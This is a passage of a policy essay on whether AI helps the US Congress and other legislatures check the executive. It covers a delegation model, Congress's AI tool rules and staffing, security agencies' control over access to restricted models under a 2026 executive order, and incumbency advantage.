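Legislatures can already buy AI that is good enough for much of the work of checking an executive, and their analysis can be useful without matching the executive's. In the US Congress, the bigger obstacles are rules that keep staff from using the most capable tools, records that only the agencies hold, and members who do not want to check a president of their own party. Legislators with hardly any staff would probably gain the most from AI, but lobbyists are using it too.

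### Why legislatures defer to better-informed executives

Congress often leaves important decisions to an agency, partly because the agency knows more. For instance, Congress may tell the Environmental Protection Agency to keep a pollutant at a safe level without saying what level is safe. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran treat delegation as a trade in which the legislature gives up some control over policy in return for the executive's expertise.

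A simple version of their model uses three quantities. The legislature has a target, such as a certain level of pollution, but cannot predict exactly what a rule will do. Its loss is the average squared distance between the result and its target, so one big miss counts for more than several small ones. If the legislature writes the rule itself, it aims at its own target and misses only because of its prediction errors, so its loss is their variance, σL².

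The executive predicts better, so its variance, σE², is smaller. But it aims at a different target, a distance b away from the legislature's. If the legislature delegates the decision, it therefore loses b² + σE². (The two parts simply add up because the executive's errors average out to zero.) The legislature does better to delegate when

b² + σE² < σL²

The table uses made-up numbers to illustrate what AI could change. The disagreement, b, is 2 throughout, so b² is 4.

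| Situation | Loss if the legislature decides | Loss if it delegates | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI (σL² = 6, σE² = 3) | 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Decide |
| Only the executive has AI (σL² = 6, σE² = 1) | 6 | 4 + 1 = 5 | Delegate |
| Both have AI (σL² = 2, σE² = 1) | 2 | 4 + 1 = 5 | Decide |

In the second case the legislature willingly gives up the decision, because doing so cuts its loss from 6 to 5. The executive gains much more. Its loss, measured from its own target, falls from 4 + 6 = 10 when the legislature decides without AI to 1 when the executive decides. If the legislature then gets AI and takes the decision back, the executive's loss rises to 6. So an executive with better AI has a reason to keep that AI from the legislature.

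The legislature can keep the decision even with worse analysis than the executive's, as long as the gap between their variances is smaller than b², where b measures how far the two disagree. If b is 2 and the executive's variance is 1, the legislature's must stay below 5. If b were 1, it would have to stay below 2. A Congress that largely agrees with the president would therefore hand over decisions even if his AI were only a little better, while a hostile Congress could often make do with a public model several months behind his.

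Epstein and O'Halloran found some support for this in major American laws passed since the Second World War. Congress gave agencies less discretion when the other party held the presidency. John Huber and Charles Shipan, in *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), also considered the legislature's own resources. They found that American states wrote more detailed laws on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, when the legislature both disagreed with the governor and had the capacity to write them. That suggests better analysis will do little to strengthen checks on the executive when the legislature agrees with it.

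The model treats the legislature as one person, but members of the president's party may support a policy they would not have chosen, because the president's failure would hurt them at the next election. Party loyalty can therefore matter more than either side's uncertainty. The model also assumes that an executive uses only the powers Congress delegates to it, but an executive that ignores the law can act without that delegation.

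The model also leaves out how hard it is to take back a delegated power. An American president can veto a bill to reclaim one, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto. If Congress delegated a decision while only the executive had a new AI model, getting an equally good one six months later would not restore Congress's power unless the original law had an expiry date. A short lead in access could therefore have effects that last for decades.

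### What Congress has to work with

A member of the House may employ up to 18 permanent staff and four others, who handle the mail, the press and every subject the member votes on. For most specialised work, members depend on committee staff and on three agencies that work for Congress. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), with roughly 600 people in recent years, answers members' questions in confidence and summarises bills. GAO, the auditor, has about 3,500 people, and CBO, the budget forecaster, has fewer than 300. The executive branch has nearly three million.

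Congress once had a fourth analytical agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, founded in 1972. It studied subjects such as missile defence and genetic testing for committees of both parties, with about 140 permanent staff and a budget of some $22 million a year. A new Republican majority closed it in 1995 to save money, and the House cut its committee staff by a third that year. GAO set up a science and technology team in 2019 that does some of the same work. The office's closure suggests that Congress can lack expertise because it has chosen not to pay for it.

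Funding remains uncertain. Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, reports that a spending bill would give GAO nearly 6 percent more than in the previous year. In the same month, Congress was still waiting for important appointments at both GAO and CBO, according to *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe.

These agencies used computer models long before chatbots. *Representative Bodies in the AI Era* (Harris and Wilson, 2024) describes CBO's Policy Growth Model, which estimates how working hours, saving, investment and national income respond to changes in taxes and spending. GAO built a simulator for programmes that check applicants' identities. A user who sets the fraud target to zero can see how much harder it becomes for honest people to get benefits. Outside government, PolicyEngine lets anyone in the United States or Britain change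 a tax or benefit and estimate the effect on a household or the whole economy. An opposition party could use a tool like that to check a minister's figures without the minister's help.

GAO has gone furthest with language models. In October 2023 it introduced Project Galileo, an internal system for querying its reports, according to the Brennan Center's *Congress Must Keep Pace with AI* (2024). An older GAO tool scans committee websites for upcoming hearings so that GAO can send staff relevant reports beforehand. Both tools could help a committee find evidence that GAO auditors have already collected, but neither produces new evidence about what an agency is doing.

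CRS has been more cautious. The acting Librarian of Congress, who oversees CRS, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that CRS could not tolerate a single invented fact or bad citation. He also asked for $5.4 million for an AI platform that CRS could train on confidential congressional data. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff to use AI, objected that no AI system can meet that standard. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (Wilson, 2026), she noted that CRS had tested AI on bill summaries for years and still had a backlog of thousands of bills.

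CRS has good reason to worry, because its reports are useful only as long as both parties trust them. But a summary is easy to check against the bill, and many of these bills have previously gone without one. Wilson asked for a total of $2.15 million for training, faster security reviews and experiments at eight support offices, including $250,000 for CBO and $100,000 for CRS. Her organisation works in this field and may overrate the benefits, but the sum is about a tenth of what the Office of Technology Assessment used to cost each year.

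### Which AI tools the House and Senate allow

The House and Senate set separate rules, and both began cautiously. In April 2023 the House issued 40 licences for the paid version of ChatGPT. In June it allowed staff to use that version for research and evaluation, but only with non-sensitive data. Axios reported that the House also banned the free version. The Senate allowed three chatbots on similar terms that December. In March 2024 the House banned Microsoft's Copilot. Eighteen months later it began offering staff up to 6,000 one-year Copilot licences, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025).

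The Senate went further in March 2026, when its sergeant at arms, who is responsible for its cyber security, approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for official Senate data. 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use in the Senate* shows that each employee could have Copilot and either Gemini or ChatGPT for free. Wilson told Tews (2026), in *Can Congress Use AI?*, that the House had approved the same three tools and Claude. She has found some staff who use AI confidently, others who have never written a prompt, and members who ban it from their offices.

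NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* (2026) reported in September that Senate staff still could not use AI agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. The Senate's rules also stop AI from searching shared folders or email by itself. An aide investigating an agency therefore has to find the relevant documents and give them to a chatbot, though finding them may be the hardest part of the job. These restrictions apply to products that any company can buy. They are separate from the limits on Mythos, of which Congress got only briefings and a demonstration.

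Security is a concern because a committee's files may contain the names of officials who reported wrongdoing. Daniel Schuman, who runs a think tank on government institutions, told NPR that such tools could send data outside the Senate. But he thought incentives explained more of the delay, because the sergeant at arms would be blamed if anything went wrong. He thought the sergeant at arms would probably respond if Senate leaders pressed for faster approval.

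The House has moved faster, though its reviews can also be slow. Wilson testified that approval of a new tool could take more than a year, and that some applicants never got a formal answer. In June 2026 the House gave all its staff a secure chatbot, according to the House Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026). In July it launched a programme that lets staff build their own AI tools in a protected computing environment. The Committee on House Administration's *Chairwoman Bice Requests Funding for House AI Agent* (2026) describes a plan for "Mia", an agent that would connect to data throughout the House. The House Appropriations Committee had to approve the money first.

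House rules forbid staff to give chatbots constituents' personal details, use chatbots for personnel decisions or let them finalise legislation. Yet The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) found that most staff interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name anyone either chamber had disciplined for breaking them. An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer, including the time and the words "Claude responded", into the public summary of a defence amendment, and evidently nobody read the summary before submitting it.

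Another limitation for a body that is supposed to criticise the government is that Microsoft's Copilot, according to the Post, refuses requests to criticise a party, politician or political group. An aide could presumably still use it to find an error in an agency's budget, but might not be able to use it to write a press release about the error.

### How much Congress uses AI

About half of the House's 6,000 Copilot licences were in use by August 2026. Spending records show a smaller but growing market for other tools. POPVOX identified $70,985 of House spending on AI software in the first three months of 2026, 3.5 times as much as a year earlier. The total over five quarters was $156,693, compared with about $6.21 million spent on larger suppliers of data and software, such as Bloomberg Government and Microsoft. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reports that 44 Democratic and 27 Republican offices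 bought ChatGPT in the year to March, or about one in six members' offices. These records leave out free accounts and Copilot, so actual use is wider.

Staff mostly describe using AI for routine tasks such as writing speeches, sorting mail, looking up reporters and summarising bills. The use closest to a check on the executive was by a House subcommittee's staff, who had AI suggest witnesses for a hearing and draft questions for them. That could save time, but asking an official a good question usually requires knowing something the official would prefer not to discuss.

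Some of the most powerful members of Congress don't use AI at all, including the chairs of the Senate's armed services and foreign relations committees, according to an Axios survey relayed by Digi24's *Cine vrea să reglementeze IA în Statele Unite*. This probably matters less than it seems, because their staff do most of the analysis. Representative Cleo Fields does not use AI either, but his press secretary told the Post that AI saved her three or four hours a week.

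### Italy and Brazil

Other legislatures have mostly used AI to manage large amounts of text. The Brennan Center reported in 2024 that Italy's parliament used it to group similar amendments, and that Brazil's used a system called Ulysses to help members sort public comments on bills. The US House introduced a comparable tool in 2022 that shows how a bill would change existing law. All three can save staff a lot of reading, but none tests whether a government's forecast is right.

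The same tool can have different effects in Brazil and Italy. Brazil has a presidential system, so its legislature can use what it learns to vote down the president's bills. In Italy's parliamentary system, the government and the legislative majority usually want similar policies, so the majority has little reason to take decisions back from the government. Better analysis would help the Italian opposition mainly in arguing its case to voters and wavering coalition members.

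### Thinly staffed legislators

AI should help legislators most when they would otherwise have no analyst. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, has no full-time staff and told the Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including policy research and writing legislation. A member of Congress can ask CRS for a briefing on an unfamiliar subject, but someone in Hulse's position may have only what the governor's officials or a lobbyist gives her. Even a mediocre answer within a minute could be a large improvement for her.

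Most of the evidence that AI could give legislatures good enough analysis is about time saved. In *AI on the Ballot* (Guterman), the head of Legislaide, which sells AI to local governments, claims the company has cut the time needed to research and draft a law from three to six months to a few days. Representative Julie Fedorchak says her office saves dozens of hours a week with a searchable database of bills and constituents' material. In a 2023 experiment cited by the Brennan Center, researchers chose tasks that suited GPT-4, and management consultants who used the model completed 12.2 percent more of them, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced work of 40 percent higher quality.

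None of these results shows that legislators became better at catching an executive's mistakes. AI also carries a risk for thinly staffed legislators, because they have the fewest people to check its answers. Hulse may gain more from AI than a senator in Washington, but she is also more exposed to its errors. A small shared office of analysts, like CRS, could check the most important answers for a whole state legislature and would cost less than a researcher for every member.

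### Lobbyists

Lobbyists may gain more from AI than legislators do. By early 2024 one company was advertising software that could read the annual defence bill, which runs to more than 2,500 pages, and pick out the parts that mattered to each of a lobbyist's clients. It could also email a dozen congressional aides without the lobbyist typing anything. Lobbyists don't need the sergeant at arms to approve such a tool. They can also focus on a few provisions, while a member's staff must cover the whole bill.

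Marci Harris, head of the POPVOX Foundation, told CNBC that lobbyists and constituents were using AI to send longer and more detailed material, which made overworked legislative staff even busier. In the first half of 2026, the House processed more than 20 million messages from organised email campaigns, or about 250 a day for each member. Nobody has reported how many of these were written by AI, and mass emails were common long before ChatGPT. But if AI makes each message look more personal and better researched, staff will find it harder to decide which ones to ignore.

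AI could also help Congress depend less on lobbyists. An aide who gets a one-page summary from an oil company can ask a model for the strongest objections to it, which might once have taken a day of telephone calls. It is still unclear whether legislators or lobbyists gain more, because the available evidence consists of advertisements and interviews. Even if lobbyists gain more, the president does not necessarily benefit, because a company that dislikes an agency's rule will readily give Congress the analysis it needs to attack it. The risk is that Congress will get good analysis on issues where a rich client has a grievance, and much less on subjects such as prisons or foster care.

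### Does Congress lack information or will?

Some critics think better analysis would change little. Steven Pearlstein, who directs a University of Pennsylvania programme on fixing Congress, argues in *Congressional power, ending with a whimper, not a bang?* that members of both parties gave up power by choice. He writes that members did nothing while President Trump abolished agencies that Congress had created and refused to spend money it had appropriated, and he blames Democrats for accepting similar behaviour from their own presidents. This is an opinion article with some extravagant language, but its main examples are hard to answer because the actions were public and members did not need a forecast to know about them.

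Analysis may help a legislature check the executive only if the legislature already wants to. The creation of the Congressional Budget Office gives this view some support, because Congress was already in conflict with Nixon when it set up the office. The delegation model also supports it, since a legislature that agrees with the executive, or is too loyal to object, has no use for its own analysis.

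But information can matter to undecided members. Richard Foster's Medicare estimate, for instance, could have given a doubtful Republican a respectable reason to vote no. Members of the minority can also use good analysis to persuade voters, even if they cannot win a vote in the chamber. Pearlstein is probably right about the most prominent fights between Congress and the president, where members know what is happening and vote with their party. Information is more likely to matter on the many smaller questions that party leaders don't care about.

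On those questions, legislatures often lack records rather than analysis. At a House hearing in September 2026, witnesses from GAO and CRS said that nobody had comprehensive data on the agreements under which federal agencies pay one another for services, according to Steptoe. Members of both parties wanted more reporting. An AI could look for waste or evasion in those agreements only if Congress first made agencies record and disclose them. Secret records are even harder to get. When reporters asked what rules the Senate Intelligence Committee had for chatbots, neither party's spokesperson would say, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*.

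The midterm elections of November 2026 will partly test Pearlstein's view. Democrats won both houses, so from January 2027 Congress will disagree with the president far more but have much the same staff agencies and AI tools. If oversight increases sharply, that will be evidence that Congress had mainly lacked the will to check the executive.

In one early case, the senior Democrats on two House committees, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House in October for a briefing on the president's own use of AI. They cited reports that Trump had spent hours with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok in December 2025 and had asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, according to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. They wanted to know what records the White House kept of such conversations and who could see the data. As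 members of the minority, they could only ask. From January their party will control committees that can subpoena the same records, although the White House could still resist in court.

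## Would security agencies decide who else may use the AI?

Security agencies can keep outsiders from using an AI service that draws on secret intelligence, because they control much of that intelligence. They have less power over the model itself. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 let the director of the NSA decide which models count as unusually capable at hacking, but did not let him forbid anyone to use them. When the government cut users off later that month, the Commerce Department gave the order, and some NSA analysts lost access.

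Cowen asked whether the security establishment could veto politicians' access to AI. An agency has a veto if it can stop someone from using an AI service even when the developer and that person's own institution agree to the use. Getting a model earlier or knowing more about it gives an agency an advantage, but not a veto.

### The case for few users

Every additional user of a secret AI service is another person a foreign spy can hack, bribe or trick. Suppose each user independently has a one in a thousand chance of causing a breach in a given year. With n users, the chance of at least one breach that year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 0.8 percent for eight congressional leaders, 41 percent for all 535 members of Congress, and 80 percent if two aides per member also have access.

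By the same arithmetic, wide use in the executive branch would also be risky. At that rate, a service with 10,000 official users would almost certainly have a breach within the year, and adding Congress would hardly change the risk. The average legislator could still pose more risk than the average official, because legislators are prominent and do not go through background checks.

Unauthorised users gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that they were a handful of people in a private online chat group, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor. They had reportedly not used the model for attacks, but they still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating. SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* reports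 a spokesperson's statement that the breach had stayed within the contractor's systems and had not affected Anthropic's own.

David Lindner, the security chief of a software company, told Fortune that thousands of people at the approved organisations probably had access, so a leak was bound to happen. He also inferred that China must already have got in, but gave no direct evidence. These reports describe outsiders using the model but not reading other users' questions, which could do more damage in a government service.

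A corrupt legislator could also sell the AI's answers. In 2024 a jury convicted Senator Robert Menendez, a former chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, of taking bribes and acting as an agent of Egypt. Someone in his position with access to an AI service could ask it a buyer's questions and sell analysis that no official had written.

Members of Congress can also reveal secrets legally, because the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in congressional proceedings. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, aloud at a subcommittee meeting. An agency may see this protection as a reason to tell Congress less, but it also gives legislators one of the few ways to expose a secret that officials are misusing.

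The questions officials ask the AI can be sensitive. If a president's aides ask forty questions about blockading a port, a spy who reads the list learns what the president is considering, even without seeing the answers. Security agencies would therefore want to monitor the service. But if an agency monitored Congress's questions, it would learn what its overseers were investigating.

In a similar earlier case, Senate Intelligence Committee staff used computers provided by the CIA to investigate the agency's detention and interrogation programme. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly gained access to the committee's part of the system, and the CIA's director apologised.

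### How governments share secrets now

Members of Congress can see classified information without a security clearance because of the office they hold, though House members must first swear an oath of secrecy. Agencies still withhold much of this information, because they also consider whether a member needs a particular document. Members' aides need clearances, and the executive branch carries out the background checks.

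Under the same rule, every member could use a secret AI service but most of their aides could not. That would seriously handicap Congress, because aides do most of its analysis. Officials would also find it harder to decide what a member needs to see, because they can judge a document before handing it over, whereas an AI might combine twenty documents in one answer. The service would have to leave out any source the user had no permission to see. Two senators could then ask the same question and get different forecasts, without either knowing what was missing.

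Some intelligence reports also carry a marking that bars further sharing unless the agency that produced them approves. An answer based on reports from the CIA, the NSA and the FBI might need the consent of all three. This is the clearest case in which security agencies could veto a legislator's access, though the president could overrule them. The veto would cover only the secret data, so the legislator could still ask the same model the question without that data.

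The law allows the president to limit some briefings further. He must normally report covert actions, in which the government hides its role, to both congressional intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances he may tell only eight people: the two party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. He must give his reasons for this limit in writing, and after 180 days he must either inform the full committees or give his reasons again.

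A rule like this for the AI service would give access to four people from each party, which is fairer to the opposition than letting the majority choose. But the eight leaders usually cannot bring aides to such briefings or discuss them with colleagues, so each would use the service alone. They would still benefit, because they could ask about matters a briefer had left out. The president, not the agencies, decides whether to limit access to the eight.

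Courts rarely interfere when the executive denies someone a security clearance. Thomas Egan lost his job at a Navy submarine base after the Navy denied him one, partly because of his criminal record. In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review whether the Navy was right to deny it. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the executive is responsible for predicting who will keep secrets. Courts have since heard some claims that a clearance decision violated the Constitution, but they seldom review whether the decision was sensible.

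A president who wanted to weaken a committee could therefore refuse a clearance to its best analyst, who would probably have no useful appeal. But the Court said judges defer "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", so Congress could pass a law giving its aides access. A president might veto such a law or claim that it invaded his powers. Egan was an employee, so his case does not settle whether an agency may refuse an elected legislator. The ruling also does not help the executive control a model that anyone can buy.

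British rules are stricter. Ordinary members of Parliament do not get classified material just by being elected. The main parliamentary body that receives it is the Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members from the two Houses. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament appoints them. Ministers can withhold sensitive information from the committee, and the prime minister can require cuts to its reports. Boris Johnson received its report on Russia in October 2019, but the public could not read it until July 2020, after a general election.

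The prime minister does not fully control the committee. In 2020 its members chose Julian Lewis as chair instead of Chris Grayling, the government's preferred candidate. If such a committee had an AI service, a few opposition members could use it, but ministers would decide which data it could draw on. The committee's remit also mostly excludes operations still under way, so it could usually use the AI only after an operation had ended, for example to find out why it had failed.

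### What the order of 2 June gives the NSA

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns models that are good at hacking, which it calls covered frontier models. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified test of hacking ability within 60 days and to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and works with the government to choose those partners.

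| Decision | Who makes it under the order | Power to stop someone using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model is covered | NSA director, after consulting other officials | None; the label does not block a release |
| Whether the government gets early access | The developer | None |
| Who the trusted partners are | The developer, together with the government | Officials can object, but the order gives them no way to enforce an objection |
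| Which agencies, states, hospitals, banks and utilities get help with access | CISA, after consulting White House officials | CISA can withhold its help |

The NSA director has a strong role in the first decision. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that an intelligence agency has the final say, not a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It recommends that federally funded research centres check the tests and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, though cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

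The 30 days give the government only a small lead over the trusted partners. If capability doubles every four months, the government's models would be about 1.19 times as capable as theirs. The draft that Trump declined to sign in May had 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. That would have raised the factor to about 1.7. The government's lead over the public could be much longer, because the order does not limit how long a model may stay with the trusted partners.

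Part of the order would spread access more widely. CISA is to help other agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Congress and the courts are not on that list. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a committee could not sue under it if officials refused to make it a trusted partner.

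### What became of the framework

The administration met its deadline of 1 August but kept the framework secret. The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By early September federal agencies faced a lawsuit over it, and the advocacy group Protect Democracy had criticised the lack of detail (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). A coalition of groups from the left and right also wanted the framework published. Large AI companies had read it, but most open-source developers had not (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

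On 10 September the framework was still confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that it had happened. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted Astra, its most powerful new model, and called the process "productive." A legislator may therefore know that officials examined Astra, but not what they found or whom they wanted as early users.

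Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on attack and defence, which would be worth keeping private. That would justify hiding some test results, but it is a weaker reason to hide how officials choose the trusted partners. Semafor also cites a Politico report that the reviews would cover only the top models from American developers. If so, cheaper models would fall outside the reviews, and a legislature could keep using them.

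### Clayton's Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. The appointment may not be a victory for the intelligence agencies. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator with no background in the tech industry, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), and he had been intelligence chief only since the summer. The force's other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

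The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. According to Cybernews, its charter covers how the government learns of AI incidents and how it could respond better "under existing authorities". The charter therefore gives the force no new power to decide who may use a model. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists consumers, religious organisations and AI companies among the groups the force will work with, but no legislature.

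The force's known work so far has concerned what companies do with their own models. On 3 December its members met the six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January. None of these steps determines which politicians may use the models.

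The Justice Department has set up its own task force, which represents the department in dealings with Clayton's task force. Prosecutors should notify the department's task force, if it asks them to, before they open an AI investigation or seek charges, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Senior political appointees run the department's task force, so it too increases the administration's control more clearly than it increases the intelligence agencies' control.

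### Does the double black box create a veto?

Ashley Deeks, who advised the Biden White House on national security law, uses the term "double black box" for the combination of official secrecy and AI that even its users cannot explain. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), she worries that it will make it harder for Congress, the courts and officials inside the executive branch to tell whether an agency's use of AI is lawful and competent.

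Congress would have trouble checking the NSA's test of covered models. The threshold is secret, so a senator who asked why a model was on the list might not get a full answer. A member of the Intelligence Committee might be allowed to see the model's score, but the score would not show how the model had succeeded or whether it would do as well against a real network. To find that out, the committee would need the model and people able to test it.

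This would protect a refusal from challenge, but it would not give the agency the power to refuse. If the service uses an agency's secret reports, the agency can already withhold them, and the double black box makes it very hard for Congress to show that the agency withheld too much. If a company is willing to supply Congress with a model, the June order gives the NSA no power to block it. The NSA's advantage there is that it knows more about the model than Congress does.

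An agency could still use that advantage to influence the president. It could exaggerate a danger that nobody else was able to measure, and he might restrict the model as a result. But others can also give such warnings, and the one behind the June export controls came from Amazon. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the jailbreak "simple" and said other public models had similar weaknesses. Congress could test a claim like Anthropic's on public models without secret information.

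### Rival agencies and voluntary rules

The security agencies do not act together. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) notes that the NSA kept using Mythos despite the Pentagon's warnings about Anthropic. This division helps outsiders when any one agency can grant access, because they can ask one agency if another refuses, but it hurts them when every agency must agree, as with an answer drawn from several agencies' secret reports.

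The White House has also taken more control for itself. In November the Associated Press quoted two former officials as saying that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, carried by América TeVé). The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent head. Congress had begun asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its findings on AI safety. A strong civilian centre could have given Congress a second opinion on the NSA's tests, but this one was poorly placed to do so.

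The order is voluntary and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, which should protect developers that want to serve Congress or an opposition party. But it leaves the government's other legal powers intact, and ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

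OpenAI complied with the request to limit GPT-5.6 but said such a process should not become "the long-term default," Gold reports. Anthropic made a broader commitment. In the letter lifting the export controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). That agreement might make Anthropic hesitate to give a congressional committee a new model if the administration objected, even though no law required the company to get the administration's approval.

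## Would those in office gain over challengers and opposition parties?

Holding office would become a bigger electoral advantage only if officials had much better AI than anyone can buy. In the 2026 elections, members of Congress and their challengers had access to similar AI products, and some small campaigns used them to do work that once needed a large staff. Opposition parties preparing to govern, however, need information that only the government holds, and in the United States and Britain they depend largely on the government's permission to get it.

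### What holding office is worth

The incumbency advantage is the extra share of the vote that candidates win because they already hold the seat. Gelman and King, in *Estimating Incumbency Advantage without Bias*, showed that earlier measures were biased or inconsistent and proposed a simple regression instead:

vₜ = a + b·vₜ₋₁ + c·P + ψ·I

Here vₜ is the Democratic share of the vote in a district and vₜ₋₁ is the share at the previous election. P is 1 if Democrats held the seat before the election and −1 if Republicans did. I is 1 if a Democratic incumbent is running, −1 if a Republican incumbent is running and 0 if neither is. ψ is the incumbency advantage. In effect, the method takes districts with similar voting histories and compares those where the incumbent is running again with those where the incumbent's party has a new candidate.

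FairVote's *U.S. House results can be predicted with 98% accuracy* (2024) estimates that incumbents' advantage in US House elections fell from about six percentage points through the 2000s to 1.1 points in 2024. FairVote campaigns for a different voting system, and estimates vary with the method. *Social Media and Political Contributions* (2020) cites research that found an advantage of 8 to 10 percent in the 2000s. The decline is still plausible, because American voters now seldom choose one party for president and the other for Congress.

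British MPs have a small personal vote, which their party loses when they retire, according to *Incumbency advantage of UK members of Parliament 1959-2010*. Researchers have usually estimated it at one or two percentage points. Before the 2024 general election, PoliticsHome's *Tories Could See Bigger Swings Against Them* quoted the political scientist Rob Ford as saying that a personal vote could decide only close contests. With a ten-point national swing against their party, many MPs would lose however large their personal vote.

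Incumbency may not be an advantage everywhere. *The Global Incumbency Advantage* finds that parties and candidates who win national elections are more likely to keep power in North America and Western Europe, but that the effect fades quickly and is weak or reversed in some other regions. Its meta-analysis of 94 estimates from local and legislative elections in 29 countries also finds effects that vary in size and direction.

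An AI service that gave every House incumbent one more point would therefore change few results. FairVote projected only 28 toss-up seats in 2024. Those seats could still decide control of the House when majorities are small. But incumbents from both parties would have the service, so much of its effect on the party balance would cancel out.

One point of the vote can matter little. In the November 2026 midterms, Democrats won the national House vote by 14 points and took 47 seats from Republicans, according to NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026). CBS News' *All the House districts that flipped in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reported that Victoria Spartz of Indiana lost a seat she had won by just over 18 points in 2024. Holding the presidency can even be a handicap. The president's party lost House seats in 18 of the 20 midterms from 1946 to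 2022, according to Hindustan Times' *Midterms have gone against US president's party for decades* (2026).

A bigger incumbency advantage might not make House members less likely to lose their seats. Ebanks, Katz and King calculate in *How American Politics Ensures Electoral Accountability in Congress* that the probability of a House incumbent losing has stayed high and roughly constant for decades, although the incumbency advantage rose and fell a great deal.

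### How an official service could help at the polls

Congressional staff spend much of their time on casework, helping constituents with problems such as a late pension or a lost visa application. In *Constituency Service and Incumbency Advantage* (1991), King estimated that an extra $10,000 in the average American state legislator's budget gained that legislator about 1.5 percentage points at the next election. If AI lets the same staff handle more cases, it could help incumbents as a bigger budget would, though the effect is probably smaller now that voters are more loyal to parties.

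Challengers can't match incumbents' casework, however good their AI is, because a federal agency will discuss a constituent's claim with a member of Congress's office but has no reason to discuss it with a rival campaign. Even an ordinary chatbot available to both sides could therefore favor incumbents by helping them with casework.

Better policies could also win votes for incumbents, though voters would benefit too. This would mainly help presidents and prime ministers, because voters seldom credit one legislator among hundreds with a growing economy.

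Early knowledge of economic news is harder to defend. In June 2018 President Trump received the monthly jobs figures the evening before their release. About an hour before officials published them, he wrote on Twitter that he was looking forward to seeing them. The figures were good. An AI that could read employers' payroll tax payments might give a president a fair estimate of the figures weeks ahead. The president could use that time to schedule a speech or prepare an excuse, but could not change the date of the election.

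A British prime minister can choose the election date, within a five-year limit. Rishi Sunak called the 2024 election on the day official figures showed that inflation had fallen to 2.3 percent, and he still lost heavily. Better forecasts would help a prime minister most when the race is close and the economy is about to change direction.

### Separating official questions from campaign questions

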